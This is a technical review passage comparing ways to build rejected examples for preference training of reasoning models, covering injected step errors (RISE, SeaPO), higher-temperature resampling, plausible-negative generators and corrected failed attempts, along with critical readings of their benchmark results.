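A language model can write mistakes that no fixed rule covers, such as a missing term in a sentence that otherwise reads normally. RISE, the method in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, has a model edit a correct step to introduce a given kind of error. Step-Controlled DPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, samples from the model more randomly and keeps the attempts that end in a wrong answer. Both methods take less setup than a prover, but they guarantee less about the error.

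### Editing one step at a time

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* came out in 2024, and a computational linguistics conference published it in July 2025. Its starting point is that models often choose a sensible next step and then carry it out badly. On MATH, such slips made up about 75% of the errors of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. RISE builds its training pairs in five stages:

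1. The model writes five solutions to each of about 8,900 problems, mostly from AQuA, GSM8K and reworded versions of GSM8K and MATH. A problem is usable if at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong.
2. One right and one wrong solution form an ordinary pair of whole solutions.
3. For each step of the right solution, a program picks an error type at random, and the same model edits the step to contain that error. The prompt includes the question, the earlier steps and the current step.
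4. The program drops any edited step that differs too much from the original.
5. Training uses the whole-solution pair and a few of the remaining edited steps, one per problem for Qwen2 models and three for Llama 3.1 models.

For an edited step, the loss compares only that step with the original, as in Step-DPO and *PORT*.

The table applies the five error types to a pencil solution whose first two calculations are on one line, "12 × 8 − 15 = 81". The last column gives each type's share of the errors that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made on MATH.

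| Error type | Operation | Edited step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | Replace | 12 × 8 − 15 = 72 | 33.5% |
| Wrong number or symbol substituted | Replace | 12 × 9 − 15 = 93 | 28.0% |
| Missing term | Delete | 12 × 8 = 96 | 6.5% |
| Wrong order of terms | Swap | 12 × 15 − 8 = 172 | 1.4% |
| Wrong operation sign | Replace | 12 × 8 + 15 = 111 | 1.5% |

The remaining 29% of errors fell outside the list. If the program picks each type equally often, 40% of its requests are for a wrong order or a wrong sign, but these two types account for only 3% of this model's errors.

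*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* assumes that almost any change to a mathematical step makes it wrong, so even a small model can reliably inject errors. But a model told to swap two terms might write "8 × 12 − 15 = 81", which is still correct, and DPO would then train the target model to avoid a valid step.

The fourth stage filters pairs by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The main experiments use a threshold of 0.05, which must be a fraction of the text's length because the raw count is a whole number. Changing 81 to 72 in the 12-character line "96 − 15 = 81" gives a distance of 0.17, so the filter drops the pair. The same change in the 83-character sentence "After removing the 15 broken pencils, 96 − 15 = 81 pencils remain for the children." gives 0.024, so the pair is kept. The filter is therefore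 more likely to keep pairs with wordy steps. Thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2 gave similar accuracy, within 0.8 points.

### A likelihood term that switches on when needed

The original and edited steps are nearly identical, so DPO can make the correct one less probable too. RISE adds a likelihood term that applies only when this has happened:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}_{[r<0]}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

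The first two terms are the DPO losses for edited steps and for whole solutions. The third is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen text, and λ is 0.05. The value *r* is the chosen text's log-ratio against the reference model. The indicator in front of the last term is 1 if *r* is negative and 0 otherwise. A negative *r* means that the chosen text has become less probable than it was at the start.

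RISE sets β to 0.4 for its smaller models, so the gradient weight is 0.2 when the margin is zero. If the chosen text has lost probability, the likelihood term adds 0.05 to the upward push on it, for a total of 0.25, assuming the term sums over tokens. The downward push on the rejected text stays at 0.2. At a margin of 5, the DPO weight is about 0.048, so the likelihood term roughly doubles the upward push. This term stays constant until the chosen text recovers its lost probability, whereas the penalty in DPO-Positive fades as the pair's loss falls because it is inside the logarithm.

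For an edited step, *r* covers only that step, so the earlier lines could lose probability without activating the likelihood term. The whole-solution pair addresses this because its chosen side is the same correct solution and its *r* covers every line. Removing the likelihood term reduced accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, which suggests that loss of probability was not a severe problem in these experiments.

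### What RISE gained

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training. SVAMP is a set of school word problems that the training data did not include.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 85.4 → 88.4 | 52.2 → 59.9 | 66.5 → 69.7 | 89.3 → 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 → 87.9 | 48.3 → 51.0 | 55.9 → 61.4 | 85.7 → 87.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 93.1 → 94.0 | 68.8 → 69.8 | 78.3 → 79.1 | 93.1 → 93.8 |
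| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.9 → 95.2 | 65.0 → 66.4 | 77.1 → 78.7 | 93.0 → 93.5 |

The large gain on MATH is specific to Qwen2-7B. The 72-billion-parameter model gained about one point on each test. Neither large model improved on AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems: Qwen2-72B solved four before and after training, and Llama-3.1-70B solved seven. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* attributes this to the difficulty of the exam, which models fail for reasons other than slips. The exam is also too short to detect a one-point gain, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On Odyssey-MATH, which has 387 competition-level problems, Qwen2-72B rose from 45.7% to 49.4% and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 60.4% to 60.0%.

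Most of the gain for Qwen2-7B did not depend on injected errors, as the ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) show.

| Training of Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| SFT on the same chosen solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |
| DPO on whole-solution pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| DPO on edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Full RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 |
| RISE without the likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 |

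Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct solutions scored 59.1% on MATH, more than training on either kind of pair alone. RISE's lead over SFT is 0.8 points, or 40 of the 5,000 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The mathematics scores are therefore weak evidence that Qwen2-7B learned anything from seeing the errors.

Preference training had a clearer advantage over SFT on other tasks. SFT reduced the model's score on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5%. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, the share of correct cells fell from 21.5% to 12.5% with SFT and rose to 23.2% with RISE. DPO on whole solutions also avoided these large drops, scoring 45.1% on HumanEval and 20.8% on ZebraLogic, so most of the benefit comes from preference training in general.

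The best evidence for the edited steps is that RISE scored higher than whole-solution DPO on both GSM8K and MATH in every comparison. The comparisons covered four small models, one of them trained on two sets of problems, and the gains ranged from 0.06 to 1.7 points, averaging about 0.9. However, RISE also trained on two to four times as many pairs, and no experiment gave ordinary DPO the same number, so the extra training could explain part of the difference.

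### Which errors helped, and which remained

Qwen2-7B scored 59.9% on MATH with a random mixture of error types. It scored 59.0% when the edits were mainly miscalculations, 58.6% when they were mainly wrong substitutions and 58.7% when they were mainly missing terms. Mixing error types seems to help, although the differences are small.

The list of types may not be necessary. When the prompt asked for an error without naming a type, the model reached 59.7% on MATH and 88.3% on GSM8K. It is unclear which errors the model wrote, so they might have covered much the same types as the list.

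The best number of edited steps per problem was one for Qwen2-7B and three for Llama-3.1-8B, whose solutions are about three steps longer. Sampling more solutions per problem made more problems usable but reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect the additional problems were ones the model almost always solved or almost always failed.

GPT-4o identified and classified the first error in each model's MATH solutions. RISE reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms relative to the untrained model, but ordinary DPO did not. Errors that fit none of the listed types, mainly misunderstandings of a problem or concept, became more common after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE.

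In one published example of the kind of slip RISE is meant to prevent, Qwen2-7B was asked for the maximum of 4(*x* + 7)(2 − *x*). Before RISE training, it expanded the product with every sign reversed and answered −81. After training, it expanded the product correctly and answered 81.

The counts by error type are somewhat uncertain, because a manual check of 50 of GPT-4o's classifications found 46 correct. RISE left about 2,005 MATH problems unsolved and DPO on whole solutions left about 2,090, a difference of 85. At the 8% error rate from the check, GPT-4o would misclassify about 160 of RISE's errors. Its mistakes may largely cancel out between the two models, but they could also account for a small difference in any one type.

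### Provoking mistakes with a higher temperature

Lu and colleagues start from a sampled solution with a correct answer and choose a random intermediate step. They keep everything up to that step and have the model rewrite the rest at a higher temperature. If the new ending leads to a wrong answer, it is paired as the rejected ending with the original as the chosen one. If not, the model generates another ending.

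The model's raw scores for the possible next tokens are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities, so a temperature above 1 brings those probabilities closer together. If the right digit has a probability of 0.95 and one wrong digit 0.05 at a temperature of 1, the wrong digit's probability rises to 0.064 at 1.1 and to 0.109 at 1.4. A high temperature from the start produced garbled text, which contains no reasoning mistake to learn from. The temperature therefore starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each new step, up to 1.4.

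They mix these pairs with ordinary DPO pairs, about 30,000 in total for each 7-billion-parameter model. Unlike RISE, the method has a control that uses the same amount of data but only ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy on MATH in per cent.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | DPO with equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
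| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Step-Controlled DPO's gain for MathCoder is only 0.4 points over the smaller DPO run. The gain over DPO with equal data is 2.2 points, but the additional ordinary pairs had made that model worse. Compared with the better DPO run in each row, Step-Controlled DPO gained 2.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points on MATH, and 1.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 0.3 on GSM8K. All the gains are positive, but only one is large enough to be convincing by itself. The provoked pairs also differ from ordinary ones in having both a shared opening and a higher temperature, and the experiments do not separate the effects of the two.

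The first error can still be anywhere after the restart. Suppose the model restarts the pencil problem after "12 × 8 = 96". It might immediately write "96 − 15 = 72", or subtract correctly and then write "81 / 9 = 8". In the second case, the loss would also penalise the correct subtraction, unless its wording matched the original solution. Long solutions can have more correct steps before the first error, and the rising temperature makes late errors more likely.

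A wrong final answer proves that something went wrong at some point after the restart, as long as the reference answer is right. RISE, by contrast, identifies exactly which step the model edited but doesn't prove that the edit made the step wrong.

### Rewriting whole answers

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, extend error injection beyond mathematics to general questions. They use UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. In the usual set-up, the best response is the chosen one and one of the other three, picked at random, is the rejected one. Sometimes the rejected response is just as good. *SeaPO* replaces it with a version of the chosen response that the model has rewritten to contain one of three errors:

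- **Correctness:** a wrong fact or calculation.
- **Logic:** a contradiction, a circular argument or an unsupported conclusion.
- **Hallucination:** an invented detail with no basis in reality.

Rao and colleagues mostly trained with KTO but also tested DPO. Without either method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.3 across tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming, knowledge and truthfulness. DPO raised the average to 64.8 with the original rejected responses and to 69.4 with the rewritten ones. KTO raised it to 65.7 and 70.2, respectively.

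The next table compares error types for the same model, trained with KTO. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the percentage of questions for which the model ranks the correct option first.

| Injected error | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Any error, no type specified | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 59.5 |
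| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 57.8 |
| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| Equal parts of all three | 56.5 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

Rao and colleagues conclude that a model improves most at a task when it trains on the errors most common in that task. Their results on TruthfulQA, where invented details were the most useful single type of error, fit this conclusion, but their results on mathematics do not. On MATH the untyped errors did best, and on GSM8K hallucinations helped more than faulty logic or calculations. As in RISE, naming the type of error seems to matter little for mathematics.

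The size of the gain on MATH is also doubtful. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* reports 74.4% on MATH for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, far above the 47.2% in *SeaPO* for the same model. The gap is probably due to differences in the prompts or in how the tests extract final answers, so some of the improvement may come from answering in the expected format. The method also left Llama3-8B worse off, with accuracy falling from 28.0% to 25.8% on MATH and from 75.1% to 72.2% on GSM8K.

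Some of the rewritten answers are too easy to recognise as wrong. In one published example, an answer about atoms in Descartes' time becomes an answer about "tiny invisible fairies". Rao and colleagues also note that responses with hallucinations tend to be noticeably shorter, so a model could learn to avoid short answers rather than learn to avoid invented facts. In a separate experiment, they varied the severity of untyped errors. Accuracy on MATH was 57.3% with minor errors and 53.3% with answers that were almost entirely wrong, which supports the use of hard negatives for mathematics. Averaged over all tasks, errors of the second-highest severity gave the best results.

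### Mistakes that pass a symbolic check

The skipped-step trace leaves out the broken pencils, but its arithmetic is correct. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) make such errors deliberately. They write each step as an operation, its inputs and its output. A program then checks that the format is valid, the output matches the operation to within a relative error of 0.00001, and the units agree.

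To make a rejected step, GPT-5.2 proposes one of two changes to a correct step:

- **A different operation.** For an object of 2 kg moving at 3 m/s, the problem asks for the kinetic energy, ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 joules. The altered step computes the momentum instead, 2 × 3 = 6 kg·m/s.
- **A different input with the same unit.** A step that needs the final velocity might use the initial velocity. In the pencil problem, the division might use 96 pencils instead of 81.

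The language model only proposes the change. A solver then recomputes the output, so the new step always passes the symbolic check. The resulting negatives are called constraint-preserving. They show no signs of a miscalculation, so a model can recognise the error only by relating the step to the problem.

These steps may not all be errors. The object's momentum is 6 kg·m/s, which follows from the given facts, so the step is prefix-valid. It is irrelevant, but becomes a mistake only if a later line treats the result as the kinetic energy. Some problems can also be solved in several ways, and a substituted formula might be the first step of one of them. The solver guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but the label "wrong in context" depends on GPT-5.2's judgement.

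Zi and colleagues train a process reward model on 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 altered ones, so their results are not evidence about DPO. On *ProcessBench*, the model had an average F1 of 71.2 when trained only on changed operations, 70.9 when trained only on changed inputs and 75.4 when trained on an equal mixture. Mixing types helps more here than in RISE. The main results table gives 74.2 for the complete system, so the exact score is uncertain.

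The same steps could serve as rejected steps in DPO. The chosen and rejected steps would often differ in which quantity they use, a difference that random digit errors rarely produce. For reasoning in ordinary prose, though, someone would have to turn the structured steps into sentences without changing their meaning.

### Is the requested error really there?

An edit can fail by leaving the step correct, introducing a different error from the one requested, or adding a second error. Error types also overlap. If a model changes the 8 in "12 × 8 − 15 = 81" to a 9 but leaves the result unchanged, the line has both a wrong substitution and a wrong calculation.

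Rao and colleagues used two large models to check whether answers contained a given type of error. Qwen2.5-72B flagged a correctness error in 12,367 of the original rejected answers and in 43,577 after rewriting. The counts rose from 11,249 to 45,815 for logic errors and from 6,515 to 47,069 for hallucinations. The article does not give the totals, but if there was one rewritten answer for each of the 64,000 prompts, the model did not detect the requested error in roughly three in ten. It may have missed the error in some of these.

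*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how many candidates a stricter procedure removes. The paper studies translations of mathematical statements from ordinary language into code for the Lean 4 proof assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 started from 17,825 correct translations and injected errors from a list of 28 types. One type exploits the fact that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

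| Stage | Candidates left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Errors injected | about 70,000 | 100% |
| Lean accepts the code | 56,673 | 81% |
| The label check accepts the error type | 52,521 | 75% |

The first filter removes obviously malformed statements, and the second removes another 7% of those that compile. A statement that passes both may still lack the requested error. The same model injects and relabels the errors, and it may assign a new type when relabelling. A correct new label is nearly as useful for training as the old one, but the final mix of error types can differ from the planned one.

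In a manual check of 200 samples, 98% had the right label. When experts assigned the error types themselves, their accuracy was 86.2%, and Wang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to unclear boundaries between types. A long list of precise types is therefore harder to verify than a short one.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) injected a shorter list of errors (omissions, contradictions and hallucinations) into explanations of moral judgements about images. Two human annotators confirmed the intended type in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended second error in 3.3%, most often a borderline omission that followed from adding a contradiction. These rates are probably close to the best that prompted editing can achieve, because a model had already screened the explanations before and after the edits. The annotators also only had to confirm an expected error,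 which is easier than finding one.

Wang and colleagues fine-tune a model to diagnose faulty translations, and Park and colleagues train no model, so neither project trains a reasoner with DPO. Their rates show what careful checking can find, but they don't apply directly to RISE, which uses a much smaller model to make the edits and has no comparable check.

Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. When Park and colleagues showed the explanations to 800 people, 39% of those who saw an omission noticed an error, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for hallucinations. Six vision-language models had the same difficulty. A model judge found 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the error types, with a false-alarm rate of 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the judge also objected to half of the sound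 explanations. This matters for RISE too, because its finding that fewer terms went missing after training relies on GPT-4o noticing omissions.

In arithmetic, a program could do much of the checking without a judge. It could recompute the edited line, look for each number in the problem or an earlier line, and compare the operations with those in the original. These checks would reject "8 × 12 − 15 = 81" as a failed edit, identify the wrong sign in "12 × 8 + 15 = 111", and confirm that "12 × 8 = 96" has lost a term. The lost term may not be an error, because a later line might still subtract the broken pencils.

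## Injected errors compared with the model's own mistakes

An injected error has a known position, but the model in training might never make that mistake. A rejected trace sampled from a model contains a mistake the model really made, but the wrong final answer isn't enough to tell which step caused it. Researchers have compared the two sources in mathematics and in questions about audio recordings. These experiments rarely change only the source of the rejected traces, so the details of each comparison matter as much as its result.

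### The case for each source

The main argument for sampled negatives is that they show which mistakes need removing. If a model writes "96 − 15 = 72" in 10% of its attempts at the pencil problem, eliminating that line can raise its accuracy on the problem by up to 10 points. Eliminating a scrambled line such as "27 − 64 = 30" has little direct effect, because the model would almost never write it.

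Injected errors can also fail to reflect the contexts in which a model makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested their correction training on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and multiplication. On Sudoku, a Qwen model detected 94% of injected errors but only 8% of the errors that the same base model made after ordinary fine-tuning. On multiplication, it corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of the model-made ones. They attribute the gap to the fact that a model's errors depend on context, whereas their program injected errors at random positions. The model was trained with SFT, so the results might differ with DPO.

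Training only on injected errors can also limit a verifier. *SAFE* (2026) describes a verifier that checks reasoning over several pieces of evidence. Adding hard cases from real use to the injected errors in its training data raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average. This also made the training set larger, which may explain some of the gain.

Injecting errors has an advantage over collecting the model's own mistakes on problems that the model usually solves. A model that is right 95% of the time has only a 34% chance of failing at least once in eight attempts, whereas an editor can turn any correct solution into a faulty one. Injection also lets researchers choose the type of error and know its position in advance.

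### A generator trained to be convincingly wrong

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary sampled failures are often too easy to tell from correct solutions. They train a separate model to write plausible negative samples, which look like good solutions but end in a wrong answer. This generator starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learns by reinforcement learning with the usual goal reversed. It writes eight solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The reward has four parts:

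- The format score is 1 if the solution has a reasoning part, a boxed final answer and, according to a language model, real calculations. Otherwise it is 0.
- The accuracy score records whether the final answer matches the reference.
- The reward-model score, *r*<sub>rm</sub>, comes from a 4-billion-parameter model trained to rate right solutions above wrong ones. It runs from 0 to 1.
- The reasoning score, *r*<sub>cot</sub>, is a language model's rating of relevance, consistency, obedience to instructions and freedom from repetition. It also runs from 0 to 1.

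The parts combine as follows:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{rm}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{if the format is right and the answer is wrong,}\\ 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{if the format and the answer are right,}\\ -1 & \text{if the format is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If the carried-error pencil trace scored 0.8 with the reward model and 0.9 for its reasoning, its total would be 1.85. The correct trace and the hidden-error trace could each score at most 0.5, because both have the right final answer. The reward therefore gives the generator no incentive to produce hidden errors, and DPO gets no signal to discourage them. A hidden error can even appear in a chosen trace, because Di and colleagues treat any solution from the target model with a right answer as chosen.

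The method was tested on three models already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the average over five mathematics tests, a school science test (ARC) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA).

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.06 | 36.73 | 28.03 |
| SFT on wrong traces | 43.27 | 36.44 | 26.77 |
| DPO, ordinary sampled negatives | 44.41 | 32.32 | 27.44 |
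| DPO, generator trained with a language-model judge | 44.21 | 36.55 | 25.67 |
| DPO, plausible negative samples | 45.59 | 37.36 | 28.31 |

The article prints lower averages (39.89, 32.69 and 24.77 for the last row) because it divides the sum of seven scores by eight, but this doesn't change the ranking. Plausible negatives were the only negatives that improved on reinforcement learning, and they did so on all three models. The SFT row follows *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which reports that training directly on wrong traces helps a model on unfamiliar tasks. Here it lowered the overall average every time.

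The gains over reinforcement learning are only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points, or 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 points on the mathematics tests alone. The table does not support the average improvement of 2.03% given in the article's abstract. The largest improvement in mathematics, from 11.00% to 14.67% on the AIME 2024 exam, is about one more problem out of 30.

The ordinary sampled negatives may have done unusually badly. With them, both the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Llama model scored 21.21% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. This suggests that training damaged how the models answer questions, not just their reasoning. The learning rate for DPO was 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is 20 times the rate in *Mining or Synthesis?*, another study of DPO on models of similar size. A lower rate might have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of negative.

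Another experiment gives better evidence that plausibility matters. Di and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the earlier reinforcement learning, using generators trained with parts of the reward missing. The model averaged 33.28 on the mathematics tests before training and 34.53 after training with the full method. Its average fell below the starting score, to 32.32, when the generator had trained without the reward-model score, and to 26.99 when the generator was free to write correct answers.

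The plausible errors are harder to characterise. A language model assigned one error category to each rejected solution, mostly wrong facts, theorems and definitions for the plausible negatives and faulty logic for the ordinary ones. But we cannot locate the first faulty step from either the category or the final answer. Di and colleagues report that their reward model scores plausible negatives much like correct solutions. This is weak evidence of quality, because they trained the generator to get high scores from that model.

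### Near misses in multiple-choice questions

Di and colleagues support their argument with earlier work on near-miss negatives, which are wrong but plausible answers. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained two small add-ons to the same language model, one on correct answers and the other on wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, the system picks the option with the largest value of

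$$\log p_{+}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p_{-}(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}),$$

where *p*<sub>+</sub> is the probability from the add-on trained on correct answers and *p*<sub>−</sub> is the one from the add-on trained on wrong answers.

With Mistral-7B, accuracy on ARC rose from 60.0% to 66.3% after training on correct answers, and to 81.2% when the system also used the second add-on. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred wrong answers. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points.

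Hamdan and Yuret then compared three kinds of wrong answer to the question "Which substance is a compound?":

- "Salt water" is another option for the same question.
- "Reduce the energy requirements" comes from a different science question.
- "Is playing the piano" comes from an unrelated test.

Wrong options from the same question helped most, but even unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, higher than training on correct answers alone. A phrase about playing the piano probably can't teach a model chemistry. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that wrong answers bring out knowledge the model already has.

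Another possibility is that the second add-on learns how wrong options are typically worded. The wrong options in the test come from the same source as those in the training set, so any habits of the question writers would appear in both. This explanation is especially plausible for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which the method raised accuracy from 83.2% to 96.3%, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and people wrote the right ones.

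The experiment supports using near misses rather than random wrong answers, but its short answers contain no reasoning steps. The system also keeps the two add-ons separate and only ranks given options, whereas DPO changes what a single model generates.

### Synthetic and sampled errors in audio reasoning

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic and sampled errors directly in *Long Listening Thoughts*. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound as well as text, to answer questions about speech, music and other recordings. To create the synthetic errors, they gave a larger language model the question, a correct trace and a detailed written description of the recording, and had it write a trace of similar length and format in which some detail is misheard or misinterpreted. For the sampled errors, they generated traces with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and kept those with a wrong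 answer.

Kim and colleagues tried both injected errors and the model's own mistakes in SFT and in DPO. For SFT, they followed each wrong trace with a correction. MMAU and MMAR test general audio reasoning, and MMSU tests speech understanding.

| Training | Wrong traces | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 50,000 questions | None | 75.7 | 61.1 | 64.0 |
| | Sampled | 72.9 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
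| | Synthetic | 74.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| SFT on all questions | None | 76.3 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT on all questions, then DPO | Sampled | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| | Synthetic | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

With SFT, synthetic traces did better than sampled ones on two tests and worse on the third. With DPO, synthetic traces scored 0.3, 0.0 and 0.2 points higher on the three tests. DPO with either source beat SFT by at least 0.8 points on every test, so using wrong traces in DPO mattered much more than where they came from.

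Synthesis had much better coverage than sampling. From 50,000 questions, one round of sampling gave about 4,100 usable traces in which an error leads to a correction, compared with 31,400 from synthesis. A second round of sampling gave another 4,300, but 1,800 of these were for questions already covered. The SFT comparison therefore probably reflects the number of wrong traces as well as their source.

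Kim and colleagues also measured how predictable each kind of trace is under the model, using the average negative log-probability per token. A lower value means more predictable text.

| Trace | Before SFT | Reference model for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2.173 | 0.715 |
| Wrong, sampled | 0.767 | 1.615 |
| Wrong, synthetic | 2.510 | 1.948 |

Under the reference model, the gap in average log-probability per token between correct and wrong traces is 1.233 for synthetic errors and 0.900 for sampled ones. A typical token has a probability of about 49% in a correct trace, 20% in a sampled wrong trace and 14% in a synthetic one. Synthetic traces are therefore easier to separate from correct ones, which makes them the worse choice according to the argument for hard negatives. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the separation does not by itself explain the results. It also gives DPO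 no initial advantage, because every margin starts at zero.

The sampled traces were also out of date by the time DPO began. They came from the original model and were very typical of its output, with a value of 0.767. SFT had since raised that value to 1.615, so the model was already less likely to make many of those mistakes. Wrong traces newly sampled from the fine-tuned model would be a stronger baseline to compare with injected errors.

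In one type of pair, the rejected response is a wrong trace, and the chosen response repeats that trace and then adds a correction. Because both responses contain the wrong text, nearly all of it cancels out of the margin, so DPO mainly trains the model to continue and correct itself. When Kim and colleagues replaced these pairs with more of the other types, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2% on MMAR and from 66.0% to 64.4% on MMSU, but hardly changed on MMAU. In 1,132 test responses where the fully trained model reconsidered an answer, it corrected 99 wrong answers and changed 56 right answers to wrong ones.

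### Correcting failed attempts

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACE, a method that reverses error injection by turning failed attempts into correct solutions. The model writes two solutions to each problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair, and if both are right, the method skips the problem. If both are wrong, the method gives the model one of its failed attempts and the correct answer, and the model writes a new solution. To check this solution, the method removes its final answer and tests whether the model can still get the right answer from the remaining steps. The corrected solution then becomes the chosen trace, and a failed attempt becomes the rejected one.

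The usual way to get a correct solution to a hard problem is to sample many attempts. Rao, Yu and colleagues compared PACE with DPO on solutions selected from two to 16 attempts. All methods went through four rounds, and the current model generated new solutions in each round. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
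| No further training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| DPO, 2 attempts | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DPO, 16 attempts | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

PACE took between a fifth and a quarter of the time needed for 16 attempts. Its accuracy was similar to the best alternative's on each model, with differences of 0.3 to 0.7 points and standard deviations of up to 0.7. When every method was trained on 5,000 pairs from Llama-3.1-8B, PACE reached 21.9% and the others between 21.3% and 21.4%. Some of the Llama gains may come from answer format, since the untrained model scored 29.0% on a 500-problem sample of MATH here but 42.6% in Di and colleagues' experiments.

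The ablations on Llama suggest that the corrected solutions helped mainly when paired with the model's own failed attempts. Average accuracy fell from 22.2% to 19.8% when random negatives replaced the failed attempts, and to 18.0% when the model saw the right answer but not its own failure. SFT on the corrected solutions alone reduced accuracy to 11.0%, far below the untrained model.

The study also measured how often solutions with right answers contain bad reasoning. Three mathematicians with doctorates checked solutions by Qwen3-8B that had passed an automatic answer check. They rejected 28% of the solutions to problems where two attempts were enough to produce both a right and a wrong answer, and 49% for problems that needed five to eight attempts. The criteria were strict and counted unjustified jumps as errors, but the increase supports the concern that sampling many solutions to hard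 problems yields answers that are right by luck.

PACE also has this problem. In one published example, *z* = *bi* is an imaginary number and the task is to find |*a* + *z*|. The corrected solution contains "2*b* = *a*" where the equation requires 2*b* = −*a*. With *b* = −1, that line would give *a* = −2, but the solution continues with *a* = 2 and reaches the right answer. The chosen trace therefore contains a hidden error. The check that removes the final answer can't detect it, because the later steps still lead to the right result.

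The failed attempt in that example opens almost like the corrected solution, but the wording differs slightly in the first step. The two traces therefore have different prefixes from that point on, and their shared reasoning cancels only approximately. PACE pairs resemble error-injected pairs, but their prefixes do not match exactly and the position of the error is not known.

### Choosing and weighting sampled mistakes

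A third approach uses ordinary sampled solutions but selects the most useful ones. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025) use a program that compares each solution with a reference and scores six kinds of difference: content, missing or redundant steps, step order, logical consistency, calculations and the final answer. The weighted sum of these scores is the solution's wrongness. From a pool of about 600,000 solutions, they keep about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution has a moderate wrongness, between 0.3 and 0.7, and a clear structural or logical fault.

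In their example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price, $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20. It gets the full penalty for its final answer, a penalty of 0.41 for logic, and little for anything else, which gives a wrongness score of about 0.37. The wrong step is easy to identify, but the solution also calculates the discount differently from the chosen solution, so DPO would also penalise some of its correct steps.

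The method gives each pair a weight based on

$$w = \text{wrongness} + (1 - \text{confidence}) + \frac{\text{perplexity}}{100},$$

where confidence reflects the model's probability for the final answer and perplexity measures how unexpected the whole text is. The formula partly works against the selection, which looks for solutions that the model writes with confidence. Perplexity typically runs from 5 to 150, so it can also influence the weight more than wrongness does. The effect is mild, though. In a batch of two pairs with raw weights of 1 and 2, the final weights would be 0.9 and 1.1.

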